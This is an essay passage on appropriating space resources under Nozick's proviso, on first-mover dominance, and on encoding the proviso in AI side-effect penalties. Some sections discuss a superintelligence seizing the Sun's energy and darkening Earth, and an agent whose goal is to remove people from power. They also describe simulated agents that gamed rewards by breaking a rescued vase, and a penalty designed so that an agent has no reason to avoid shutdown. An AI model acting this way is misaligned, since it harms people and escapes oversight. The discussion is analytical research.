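SpaceX therefore has seven years before it must have any of these satellites in orbit. It would then have to launch 400,000 satellites between 2035 and 2038, or about 30 times as many each year as the world launched in 2025. It expects its reusable Starship rocket to make this possible. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) notes that the order does not specify whether SpaceX must launch the full million.

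Others want the same orbits. The FCC's *Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026) lists a request from Blue Origin for up to 51,600 data-centre satellites, all in sun-synchronous orbits, and warns that decisions may depend on applications "earlier in the queue". IEEE ComSoc's *SpaceX FCC filing to launch up to 1M LEO satellites* mentions a Chinese filing with the ITU for about 200,000 satellites. Marcia Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) cites a list of nine companies with plans for orbital data centres. Five of them are American, and so far only SpaceX has approval.

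David (2026), in *SpaceX "Starmind" Constellation*, reports that the FCC justified its decision by the benefits to American leadership in space and AI. The FCC also held that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction. The American Astronomical Society replied that no other licensing agency can take these effects into account. Astronomers are in much the same position as Matthew Kramer's neighbour who wanted the rhinoceroses left alone. They do not want orbits of their own, so no number of orbits left free by SpaceX makes up for a brighter sky. SpaceX says it is designing the satellites to be too faint to see with the naked eye.

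Nobody charges SpaceX rent for the orbits it uses. An equal-share theorist would want it to pay most for the sun-synchronous bands, and the price could rise as those bands filled up. The payments would go to everyone, including people in countries that will never launch a satellite.

### Stopping at one eighth

Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan propose that, as long as the space economy grows exponentially, humanity as a whole should use at most one eighth of the solar system's exploitable material and leave the rest as wilderness. They exclude the Sun's material from the total, and perhaps Jupiter's, because Jupiter's gravity may make extraction too hard.

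Elvis and Milligan estimate that even an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's known reserves. Their numbers put it at a little over half a million times those reserves if the four largest asteroids are excluded.

Elvis and Milligan set the limit as low as one-eighth because use that keeps doubling would grow from an eighth of a resource to a quarter, then half, then all of it in only three doublings. World iron production has doubled about every 20 years since 1800, which is growth of about 3.5 percent a year. At that rate, they expect the space economy to reach the one-eighth mark after 400 years, or 20 doublings. People would then have 60 years to stop expanding. New discoveries would add little time. The Kuiper Belt, beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much material as the asteroid belt, but this would last only about three more doublings.

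The table applies the same reasoning to other growth rates. The last row is for an economy in which machines build more machines and double their number every year.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Years to reach one eighth | Years left after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 700 | 105 |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 400 | 60 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 145 | 22 |
| 100% | 1 year | 20 | 3 |

Three years is very little time to agree on new rules. To get 60 years' warning at that speed, people would have to stop at one part in 2⁶⁰, which is practically nothing. Elvis and Milligan considered earlier limits of a sixteenth or a thirty-second but rejected them because small errors in the growth rate make such early warnings unreliable. For an economy run by fast machines, a limit on the rate of growth might work better than a limit on the total. Elvis and Milligan allow for something similar, since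 they would drop the one-eighth limit if people could reliably halt growth.

Elvis and Milligan's argument is about running out of resources. It requires only the premise that people should care about those who will live within the next 500 years, and does not depend on any duty to the asteroids. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) describes a more demanding tradition, in which people have obligations to planets and moons themselves and should leave them as untouched as possible.

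The limit does not specify who gets the eighth, so one company could comply while using all of it, leaving everyone else with nothing they were allowed to use. Reserving the other seven eighths would also make usable material scarce sooner, so a proviso on individual takers would matter earlier. Elvis and Milligan would leave the details to negotiation. They suggest, for example, that restraint in one place could offset heavy use in another, and that a tonne from Ceres, the largest asteroid, might count double.

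A limit on the use of minerals would also limit how much sunlight could be collected, because collectors are built from minerals. Elvis and Milligan think an eighth of the asteroid belt's iron may not be enough for a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that surrounds the Sun and catches nearly all its light.

### Whether a superintelligence would spare Earth's sunlight

Some people who want faster AI development argue that superintelligent systems, meaning ones far more capable than any human, would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Eliezer Yudkowsky replies with an analogy in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. A system with a Dyson sphere could leave a hole in it so that sunlight still reached Earth, which would reduce the energy it collects by 4.5 parts in ten billion. That is the same proportion as $77 out of the $170 billion that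 the French businessman Bernard Arnault owned. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but Yudkowsky argues that this is no reason to expect him to do it.

Yudkowsky also does not expect people to be able to buy the light. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In his example, one country needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and the other needs 50. If each does more of what it is relatively good at and they trade, they need only 25 and 45 hours. This shows that trading is better than leaving each other alone, but not that it is better than taking the other country's land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but the work of many was worth less than the hay they ate. Similarly, a superintelligence would buy from people only if they could use Earth's sunlight to make something more valuable to it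 than it could make with the same light.

The argument assumes that some superintelligence would want all the light, and Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect this. First, developers train AI systems to solve hard problems, which rewards persistence, and if one system were content with a small solar panel, its developer would build another that was not. Second, a system would want all the light if it had even one goal that it could always serve a little better with more energy. The second reason weakens the hope that AI systems will happen to be unambitious more than the hope that they will accept a constraint. An agent can want as much energy as possible and still refuse to take what belongs to others, just as an ambitious company can refuse to steal.

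Some critics object to the analogy because people would be asking to keep light they already use, not asking for a gift. They say blocking the sunlight would be more like taking over someone's tiny business, making a fortune with it and then refusing the former owner a pension of $77. This is a good reply about what a superintelligence would owe, because on nearly every reading of the proviso, blocking the sunlight would make people worse off than under common use, whereas Arnault does not make a stranger worse off by keeping his money. But the reply affects what the system would do only if the system cares what it owes.

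Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that a superintelligence might care about people slightly, and that this may be enough for it to keep them alive because doing so would take so little of its resources. Suppose it devoted a trillionth of the Sun's output to them. That is about 380 trillion watts, or nearly 20 times what humanity uses now, and Yudkowsky calculates that 800 billion watts would power every human body. But Earth receives about 450 times as much sunlight as the system would be setting aside, so people might survive in artificial habitats while Earth went dark. Leaving Earth its sunlight would matter less to a system that also controlled other stars, since that sunlight would be a smaller share of its energy. Slight concern could also go wrong if the system valued people but not what they want for themselves.

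Others argue that taking the sunlight would be risky for an AI, because people might fight back or other powerful systems might distrust an AI that had destroyed its makers. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to be far too strong for human resistance to matter. It could still spare Earth out of fear of other systems, but only while some were powerful enough to threaten it.

How much a superintelligence would have to give up to comply also depends on how the proviso is read. Leaving Earth its sunlight would satisfy the Nozickian reading only while people could not have used more of the Sun's output. If everyone alive had an equal claim to that output, each person's share would be about a quarter of the sunlight that reaches Earth. A superintelligence with one share would still have over 2,000 times the power humanity uses today, but it would have to give up or pay for almost all the rest.

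An agent that accepts even the weakest proviso cannot justify darkening Earth, because leaving Earth its sunlight would reduce the agent's energy supply by only half a billionth. An agent that accepts no proviso would still have a reason to take the light for that small gain, so other people would have to make taking it worse for the agent than leaving it.

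## Whether being first justifies becoming dominant

A party is dominant when its lead in resources is so large that others can no longer resist it or do without it. Countries have usually become dominant by conquest. Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI, asks in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether the country that leads in AI could become dominant just by growing faster than everyone else, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He leaves aside whether other countries would use force to prevent it.

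### How a lead could widen

In recent history economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same rate, one that starts eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large. Davidson expects this to change if AI systems and robots can do all the work that people do. An economy could then use its output to build more workers, who would produce more output and so more workers. Larger economies would grow faster. He illustrates this with the equation

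Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose k is 0.01 and two blocs start with outputs of 60 and 40. They don't trade with each other or copy each other's technology.

| Time | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Shares of the total |
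|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% and 40% |
| 1 | 150 | 67 | 69% and 31% |
| 1.5 | 600 | 100 | 86% and 14% |
| 1.65 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% and 2% |

In the equation, the larger bloc's output becomes infinite at a time of about 1.67, so physical limits would have to slow growth before then. The smaller bloc never gets poorer. By time 1.5 its output is two and a half times its starting level, although its share has fallen from 40 percent to 14 percent. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much.

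Davidson considers several objections, including that countries trade, so the relevant unit is the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and other countries would outgrow it if they traded among themselves. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. He thinks the leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The United States and its allies already have more than half.

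Another objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Making advanced chips takes specialised suppliers in several countries, and a country that stopped trading would have to rediscover much of what they know. But if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would keep its share of the total. If its economy then doubled every year, it would recover in less than two years. It could also reduce trade gradually, or negotiate from a strong position for terms that protected its lead.

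Davidson takes the spread of technology most seriously. Copying is easier than discovering, which helped Japan and China catch up in the 20th century. A rival can buy a robot and take it apart. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are, so German factories might build the new robots in Germany with advice from American AI. To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that were making its own country richer. Davidson expects only an unusually united leader would try, such as a small group that had seized power or an alliance determined to outgrow authoritarian countries.

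A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that secrets would leak much less once AI systems did the research, because no human would know them. On this view, even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow the world, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. The point about leaks is fair, but customers who buy a company's robots can still take them apart to learn how they work.

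To outgrow the rest of the world, a single company would have to expand very quickly. Davidson puts the rest of the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company with $1 trillion of machines that doubled every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. If they doubled once a year, it would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months, and a rival might well have caught up in AI by then. Davidson thinks it unlikely that one company could outgrow the world, though he became less sceptical after publishing the estimate.

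### Locking in a lead, and creating one

Davidson's other argument is about unclaimed resources, especially sunlight in space. A country with 60 percent of world output might be able to collect only 60 percent of the new energy, which would leave everyone's share unchanged. Even so, taking resources in proportion to output can make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose better technology has given one country 90 percent of world output. Other countries can catch up once its technology reaches the limits of what is possible. But if it has taken 90 percent of the solar system's energy by then, they will have far less energy to use even after they match its technology.

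To create a lead this way, a country would have to take a larger share of the new resources than its share of output. Davidson finds it plausible that being first would make this possible but does not try to settle the question. The forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* gives some reasons to expect a first-mover advantage. Collectors built in space can power the mining that supplies material for more collectors. In one published plan it discusses, 99 percent of the mining happens in the last four years of a 31-year project. The post estimates that if one party spent $500 million to start such a process, a rival that noticed four years later would need to spend $40 billion to catch up. The first party might hide the project by posing as an asteroid-mining company.

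These figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how fast machines could build collectors, and they assume that rivals wait. A commenter on the post argues that if a year's delay were decisive, nobody with the technology would wait a year. In the same discussion, Davidson suspects that Earth has so much room for growth that somebody could become dominant before going to space.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) compare space with land. Russia expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons, and the modern Russian state still benefits from that territory. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country or company could turn a temporary lead into a far larger advantage by being the first to take resources beyond Earth. It could dominate others without military action, and perhaps without ever making them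 worse off in absolute terms. On Earth, it could buy up rare minerals and good sites for power stations before others saw their importance, or put huge solar farms on the high seas.

A leader might also try to keep others out. In Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), Davidson and Avi Parrack discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They also discuss whether the country could use this capacity to lock rivals out of space. Blocking other countries' launches would take away a freedom they already have, so the case for peaceful dominance does not apply.

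### The argument for permissibility

A defender of the first mover could argue as follows:

1. The resources it takes are unowned.
2. It does whatever a taker must do to acquire them.
3. Its taking leaves nobody worse off.
4. Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just.
5. So the resulting dominance is just.

Dominance that came only from trade and building machines out of purchased materials would not depend on the first three premises. The larger bloc in the table could reach an output of 600 without taking anything unowned, much as Nozick's medical researcher could grow rich from common chemicals. Nobody would have a complaint under the proviso unless the bloc bought so much of a natural resource that others had too little. But if technology spreads, a lead based on technology will probably fade. Taking natural resources could make the lead permanent, and the proviso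 does apply to that.

Some people deny that the resources are unowned. *Star Wars*, an essay from the left-wing think tank Common Wealth, treats space as the commons of humanity and cites the Outer Space Treaty, which calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind". If this means that humanity jointly owns space, nobody may appropriate any of it without consent. The treaty's guarantee of free use fits better with a commons that nobody owns, since joint owners could charge for access or refuse it. But the treaty's ban on national appropriation still binds its members. In 2025 the acting head of NASA, Sean Duffy, said of the best part of the Moon, "We want to get there first and claim that for America." Nelson and Schuman (2026) point out in *Return to the Moon* that such a claim seems to violate the treaty. It would break a promise to other states even if the Moon had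 no owner.

The premise about acquisition supports less than a first mover might want. Writing in California Globe, Rainer Zitelmann argues that land in space should belong to whoever has the money to get there, develop it and use it. But even he would give SpaceX only an area of practicable size for building the first settlement on Mars, not the whole planet. A first mover whose machines multiplied quickly could still put a great deal to use. It also might not need ownership, because a collector that catches sunlight leaves none for anyone behind it, whether or not its operator claims to own the light.

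Nozick himself qualifies the premise about just steps, since his proviso also limits what people may build up through valid purchases. The argument therefore depends on whether the taking leaves anyone worse off.

Even a just holding may be objectionable in other ways. A writer at Mises Wire imagines someone who uses high-pressure tactics to get everyone on his block to hand over their property, without violating anybody's rights. The lack of a rights violation is a poor justification for the result, because some of the neighbours probably acted against their own interests. Vallentyne complains that Nozick often writes of permissibility and legitimacy when his real subject is justice. The distinction matters for dominance because, even if a first mover has a just title to every collector it runs, it does not follow that it may give orders to people who depend on its energy. Nozick's own example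 of peaceful dominance is a protection agency that becomes stronger than all its competitors. He says that its strength gives it a monopoly in practice, but he does not think it gains any right that other people lack.

### Whether losing the chance to appropriate is a loss

In his proviso, Nozick counts only the loss of a thing's use, not the loss of a chance to appropriate it. The proviso therefore greatly helps a first mover in space, since nobody else uses most of what that first mover appropriates.

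Opportunities have value, since companies pay for licences to look for oil before anyone knows whether there is any. But people who lose an opportunity often have no grounds for complaint. Suppose ten equally fast companies race to an asteroid worth $100 million. Each has a one-in-ten chance of winning, worth $10 million before costs. Nine of them end up with nothing, but they have no complaint because they had a fair chance.

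Suppose instead that one company is certain to win. The other nine have no chance, so if we measure each company's loss as the prize multiplied by its chance of winning, they lose nothing. On this measure, the further ahead a first mover is, the less it takes from others. This seems backwards, because the measure ignores what the others could have done later if the asteroid had stayed open. A permanent title takes away those later chances, which a title that expires when others could have arrived would preserve.

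A rule that counts the loss of nearly all opportunities as a violation is more plausible than one that counts every lost opportunity, because under the stricter rule every successful competitor would wrong the others. A person who misses one asteroid can look for another, but once a single party has taken them all, nobody else can own one without its agreement. Under the more lenient rule, taking the last tenth of the asteroids is worse than taking the first tenth.

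Other countries could also lose the ability to defend themselves. In the table, the smaller bloc starts with two thirds of its rival's output and ends with a fiftieth. It might have caught up later if the solar system's energy had stayed open, so a permanent claim to that energy can deprive it of security as well as income. Nozick would probably not count this as a loss, since having a strong neighbour violates nobody's rights. But this loss is the reason to worry about dominance, and people can suffer it while getting richer.

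### Verdicts on one case

Suppose a first mover permanently claims nearly all the sunlight that does not reach Earth. Nobody else could have used this light for 30 years. People keep everything they already had on Earth, and they gradually become richer. If we measure what they lose in welfare, the readings of how much an appropriator must leave give these verdicts:

| Reading | If the first mover pays nothing | If it pays |
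|---|---|---|
| No limit | Permissible | It owes nothing |
| Nozickian | Permissible for 30 years, then not | Permissible if others do at least as well as they would have with the light open to all |
| Sufficiency | Permissible if everyone has enough | Permissible if the payments bring everyone up to that level |
| Equal share | Permissible only up to one share | Permissible at the competitive price of the excess |
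| Equal opportunity | Not permissible | Permissible if the payments make opportunities for well-being equal |
| Joint ownership | Not permissible without consent | Permissible on terms everyone accepts |

Unless everyone jointly owns the light, a first mover that can afford to pay may become dominant. Under the equal-share reading, the price could be low because nobody else could bid for the light at first. The equal-opportunity reading would make the first mover pay the most, but it equalises welfare and would leave the first mover in control.

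The verdict may change if the proviso protects something other than welfare. In the verdicts below, the proviso requires only that others have at least as much of whatever it protects as they would under common use.

If the proviso protects resources, the claim is permissible for 30 years, as before, but after that the first mover has to compensate others with energy or materials. If the proviso protects the number of things people are permitted to do, the claim is permissible only if the growth it brings opens up at least as many options as the claim immediately closes off.

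Mack's proviso, which protects people's ability to use their own powers, allows the claim as long as people have reliable opportunities to work and build on Earth. If they lost those opportunities, an allowance would not make up for the loss. Widerquist's standard of independence allows the claim as long as people can live on what they control without the first mover's help. If they came to rely on the first mover's energy, only payments that it could not stop would meet his standard.

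Van der Vossen's test is the hardest to pass. People on Earth can still buy land from one another, which makes them better placed than people who are rich but depend on an agent that owns everything. But if the first mover is strong enough to take the Earth too, they keep their property only as long as it lets them, and paying them more does not change this. A defender of the first mover could correctly reply that being able to steal does not make it a thief, but the test protects people from depending on another's choice, including the choice not to steal.

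### Whether others can rely on being paid

Several of these verdicts depend on payments that may have to continue for centuries. A first mover has good reason to promise other people a share while it still needs their cooperation, but once it is dominant, nobody can make it keep the promise.

In the example of ten agents and 100 units of a resource, the Nozickian price was 4 units of welfare for each of the nine who gave up the resource. If the chance of payment were only 80 percent, each would need a promise of 5 units to expect 4 on average, and would still have a one in five chance of getting nothing. Even if the chance that payments will stop for good is only 2 percent each year, they will more likely than not have stopped within 35 years.

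Some writers doubt that property itself would survive. *On Owning Galaxies* warns against expecting property rights to continue by default once AI systems far surpass people. *Dos Capital* examines the forecast that today's investors will own galaxies, and points out that it assumes everyone will respect property claims forever and at unlimited scale. The same doubts apply even more strongly to a right to be paid, because a dominant party can defend its own holdings, while people owed payments need someone else to enforce their claims.

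Will MacAskill argues in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that a leading country would have a strong interest in committing to share. If the total is large enough, a certain 80 percent of it is far better than an 80 percent chance of everything and a 20 percent chance of nothing. This is a good reason to make the promise while the outcome is uncertain, but it doesn't give the leader a reason to keep the promise after winning.

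Technology might make a first mover pay where self-interest does not. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two nations could build a treaty into their automated armies in a way each could verify, or rely on AI systems that a third party runs to enforce it. Before it became dominant, a first mover could use the same methods to commit itself to pay. Such a commitment might last even if everyone came to regret it, so a mistake in the terms could be permanent.

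A simpler solution is to transfer assets instead of promising income. If the first mover gave other people working solar collectors that they could run and protect without its help, they would not depend on its goodwill. Until it has transferred such assets or reliably bound itself to pay, a promise of future payment should not count as compensation under the proviso.

### Stopping someone who has wronged nobody

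Other people may want to stop a first mover before it becomes too strong to resist. Force is easier to justify when the taking already violates the proviso, because they are then responding to a present wrong. The first mover has no title to the excess, so others may use it and defend themselves if the first mover tries to keep them out. They should still use no more force than they need. For example, they should not destroy a mine if rent from the first mover would remedy the wrong.

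The case is harder when the first mover has complied so far and people fear only what it might do later. Nozick discusses this problem for preemptive war. A country may strike first if its neighbour is about to attack, but not just because the neighbour is growing stronger and might attack one day. He suggests that if an act would be harmless without a further decision to do wrong, others may prohibit it only when it is planned as a step toward that wrong. Collecting sunlight is harmless in this sense, so on this principle others may not destroy a country's collectors merely because it could later use the energy for weapons.

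The principle applies less clearly to an artificial agent. If an agent already has the goal of removing people from power as soon as it safely can, collecting energy is part of a plan to do wrong, even if the agent has not harmed anyone yet. Others may be unable to tell whether it has such a goal.

Rothbard's view is stricter than Nozick's. Mack says in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia Individualist Anarchism vs Minimal State* that Rothbard told Nozick that even a minimal state, which exists only to protect rights, would have to violate some. Rothbard's chapter on the subject, reprinted by Mises Daily as *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, attacks Nozick's story of a state that emerges from a dominant protection agency without violating anyone's rights. A follower of Rothbard would say that anyone who uses force against a peaceful first mover is the aggressor. Nozick's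 later work also limits force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* quotes his view that a society should use coercion only to demand respect for people's negative rights. This would rule out forcing a first mover to be generous, but it would not rule out using force to stop it from taking what the proviso forbids.

The usual rule against acting too early assumes that people can respond later if something goes wrong. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* considers distant star systems where nobody could punish violations afterwards, and concludes that people must prevent them in advance. A party about to become too strong for anyone to resist raises the same problem on Earth. But if the prospect of such dominance were enough to justify an attack, countries would be justified in attacking any rising power that might one day dominate them,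 and rising powers would then have a reason to strike first.

Nozick's account of risk suggests a middle course. He thinks people may prohibit some dangerous activities if they compensate those they stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* point out that he never says how much they would owe to someone who was reliable but had not been able to prove it. An honest first mover would be in that position. Other countries could require it to stop short of dominance until it had made its commitments binding, and compensate it for the delay. A ten-year delay would waste a tiny fraction of the Sun's energy, since the Sun has billions of years left. But the delay could be disastrous for a country whose rivals kept building, so the pause would have to apply to everyone.

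People can also slow a first mover down without force. They may refuse to sell it chips or launches, because it has no right to their trade. They may also collect sunlight themselves while some remains unclaimed.

### What institutions should allow

Institutions may forbid an agent from taking resources even when that agent could take them without wronging anyone. A speed limit applies even to drivers who could safely go faster, because the people who set it cannot judge each driver separately. Rules for space likewise have to cover agents whose intentions nobody can check.

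Whoever sets the rules must also consider how people will behave in anticipation of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a race for new resources rewards whoever is most willing to grab them first, and so favours the least conscientious. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality*, a 2026 forum post, adds that if people expect to keep forever whatever they hold when human-level AI arrives, they have a reason to take reckless bets and oppose safety measures that might delay their gains. Both concerns apply even if no single taking is unjust. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could if exclusive grabs clearly violated international law.

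LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues for keeping the institutions that industrial countries already have. Marx saw wages under pressure and capital accumulating in few hands, and predicted a crisis that would require a radical transition. Instead wages rose, inequality fell and power spread more widely. *Liberalism Forever* credits this to the combination of property rights, freedom of contract and democratic government. The history is strong evidence for that combination, but weaker support for giving first movers unlimited permanent titles, because democratic governments could tax and regulate the owners of capital, and those owners needed workers. A dominant party with machines to do its work might not need workers, and governments might be unable to tax or regulate it.

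MacAskill lists several possible restrictions, including bans on owning certain kinds or quantities of space resources and a requirement for multilateral approval before anyone claims them. They could be set to take effect only once the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's. He particularly favours rules that lapse unless people renew them. Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations on a permanent arrangement began five years later and took another four. Time-limited rights to collect sunlight, like those Luper proposes, would likewise give another chance to people who were not ready the first time.

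Another possibility is to give everyone a share at the start. *Splitting the Sun Equally*, a 2026 post, observes that one person's share of the Sun's energy would be more than anyone could use for personal luxuries, and proposes that people assign their shares to large projects they want to support. It raises the concern that people would sell their shares too cheaply. Many Russians did this with the vouchers for state companies they received after the Soviet Union collapsed, and a few buyers soon gained control. The post therefore proposes banning sales, loans secured on the shares and very long leases. A complete ban on transfers would leave some energy unused, but short leases would let others use it without acquiring it permanently.

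The post also suggests allocating only the resources within 1,000 light years now and leaving more distant ones for later generations to distribute. People could then correct mistakes between rounds, provided nobody became so dominant in the first round that they could dictate the second.

Even the likely winners of a race have some reason to accept limits. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Any 51 of them could trade only among themselves and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Someone who expected to be among the first 51 might therefore prefer a rule that prevented the first split. Davidson doubts that the fear of later splits would restrain a single country, whose government could stop its own citizens from breaking away, or an alliance that shared an ideology.

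## The proviso as a rule built into an AI system

An engineer who wanted an AI system to respect the Nozickian proviso would need a rule that a computer can check. The simplest version is that an action is permissible only if, for every affected party i,

V_i(after) ≥ V_i(baseline)

V_i is a measure of how well party i is doing. The rule compares each party separately, so one person's gain cannot make up for another's loss. For the sufficiency proviso, a fixed minimum would replace the right-hand side. Either way, the designer still has to specify six things:

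- The parties: which people, animals or AI systems count.
- V: welfare, resources, freedom or independence, and a way of measuring it.
- The baseline: the situation to compare theirs with.
- The time horizon: a permanent claim to sunlight that nobody else could use for 30 years passes over 10 years but may fail over 50.
- Risk: whether V_i is an average over possible outcomes, the worst outcome or something in between.
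- Payment: whether V_i(after) includes compensation, and whether a promise of compensation is enough.

The rule is hard to write for actions with uncertain outcomes. If V_i is an average over possible outcomes, the rule lets the system gamble with everyone's livelihood. For example, it permits an action with a 99 percent chance of raising all incomes by 2 percent and a 1 percent chance of wiping them out, because the action slightly raises everyone's average income. A rule requiring that nobody actually end up worse off would forbid almost everything. If an action gives each of 8 billion people an independent one-in-a-billion chance of ending up worse off, the chance that nobody does is about one in 3,000.

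In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) describes the same difficulty for any absolute prohibition. Engineers could forbid only actions whose chance of causing harm is above some threshold. But the threshold would be arbitrary, and it would not determine which forbidden action a system should choose if it had no permissible one.

D'Alessandro also discusses an argument by Andreas Mogensen and Will MacAskill that is relevant to the time horizon. Many everyday actions slightly change when people conceive children, and therefore who is born. Someone who would not otherwise have existed has no V_i(baseline). After a century or more, nearly everyone alive could lack this value, so the rule would have to compare positions, such as that of the worst-off person at the time, instead of individuals.

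### Three baselines for one spring

Machine-learning researchers faced a similar problem when they tried to stop agents from causing unnecessary damage while pursuing a goal. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares three baselines. The paper is not about property and does not draw the parallels with Nozick and Spafford.

Suppose a village gets 10 units of water a day from a spring that is drying up and will soon give only 6. A machine drills deeper, which raises the flow to 12. It then diverts 5 units for itself and leaves the village 7.

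| Baseline | Comparison | Village's water at the baseline | May the machine divert 5 units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the machine arrived | 10 | No |
| Inaction | The machine never does anything | 6 | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | The machine drills but does not divert | 12 | No |

The starting-state baseline also penalizes a machine that never touches the spring, because the village then ends up with 6 units instead of 10. Krakovna and colleagues saw this in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry customer. Some agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, because eating it would have changed the world irreversibly.

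The inaction baseline lets an agent take back benefits it has provided. In another simulation, an agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Many versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, as it would have if they had done nothing. Spafford's amendment rules out the same behavior because it preserves earlier benefits. Nozick would probably side with the machine at the spring, since he made an exception for an owner whose precautions had kept a water hole full.

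*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It avoided both faults in the simulations. At the spring, however, the village gets all the extra water under this baseline, so the machine has no reason to drill. The machine could avoid this by fitting a pipe that diverts 5 units as it drills. Drilling and diverting would then be one action, the baseline would be 6 units, and the machine could keep its share. Whether the machine may keep a share therefore depends on how the designer divides a plan into steps.

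*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later recommended running the baseline from the beginning. In its example, an agent has to open a door to leave for the shops, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door behind it. A stepwise method can predict the breakage and penalise the agent for opening the door. But once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

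Doing nothing may be a terrible default. The 2018 paper mentions a car on a winding road, which would crash if its driver did nothing, so a stepwise penalty would ignore any coffee the driver spilled. Similarly, if an AI system ran a country's power stations, it could take a great deal and still leave no one worse off than a blackout would. Under the stepwise baseline, the more people depended on the system, the more it could take. One alternative is to ask what would have happened if the system had handed every decision to a human. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) attributes this reference point to a 2021 blog post by Kosoy, who proposed it for judging an agent's performance.

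### Penalties, and whose options they protect

These methods mostly use a penalty instead of a strict constraint. The agent gets its ordinary reward minus β × d, where d measures how far the world has moved from the baseline and β sets the weight of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty because a ban on irreversible changes would stop an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette.

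An agent that is penalized for damage will still cause any amount of it if the reward is high enough. In this respect, the penalty resembles Vallentyne's liability rule, except that the people who suffer the damage receive no compensation.

Relative reachability, the measure in the 2018 paper, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach possible states of the world. If there are four equally reachable states and an action puts one permanently out of reach, d is a quarter. Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, instead adds up the changes that an action makes to the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. In small simulated worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent most side effects.

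Both methods measure what the agent itself can do. If a machine fences off a spring and keeps the key, it can still reach the water, so relative reachability shows no loss even if a village goes thirsty. Attainable utility preservation might show a change, because it penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues included gains so that an agent would have no incentive to avoid being switched off. Penalising gains would also discourage an agent from becoming dominant, but it would discourage harmless actions too, such as digging a well where nobody else wanted one.

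Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, came closer to the proviso by measuring the future prospects of others. One of their formulas adds up

P(V) × min(V(end), V(start))

over everything the others might want, where each V scores how well some possible goal can be achieved and P(V) is its probability. An agent loses reward if it leaves others with worse prospects than they had at the start, but gains nothing by improving them.

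In one example, agents take turns with a doll and each leaves it somewhere for the next. An agent that maximises the others' average prospects moves the doll closer to most of them. An agent using the formula above leaves it where it was, because moving it would make one of them worse off. The proviso would also require this, although the formula does not guarantee it. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might still do harm and then just enough good to balance it. It might also put off finishing its task, since the penalty comes only at the end. They also have no general way to compare agents whose rewards are on different scales.

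They also tested how much weight an agent must give to others' rewards before it behaves well. Two agents needed the same key to finish a job. When the first gave no weight to the second's reward, it kept the key and scored −24, while the second scored −123. When it gave the second's reward more than a ninetieth of the weight of its own, it returned the key, and the scores were −25 and −33. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by one point and raised the second's by 90. A very small weight is enough when the agent gives up little by complying, but it would not stop an agent from keeping something that was worth more to it.

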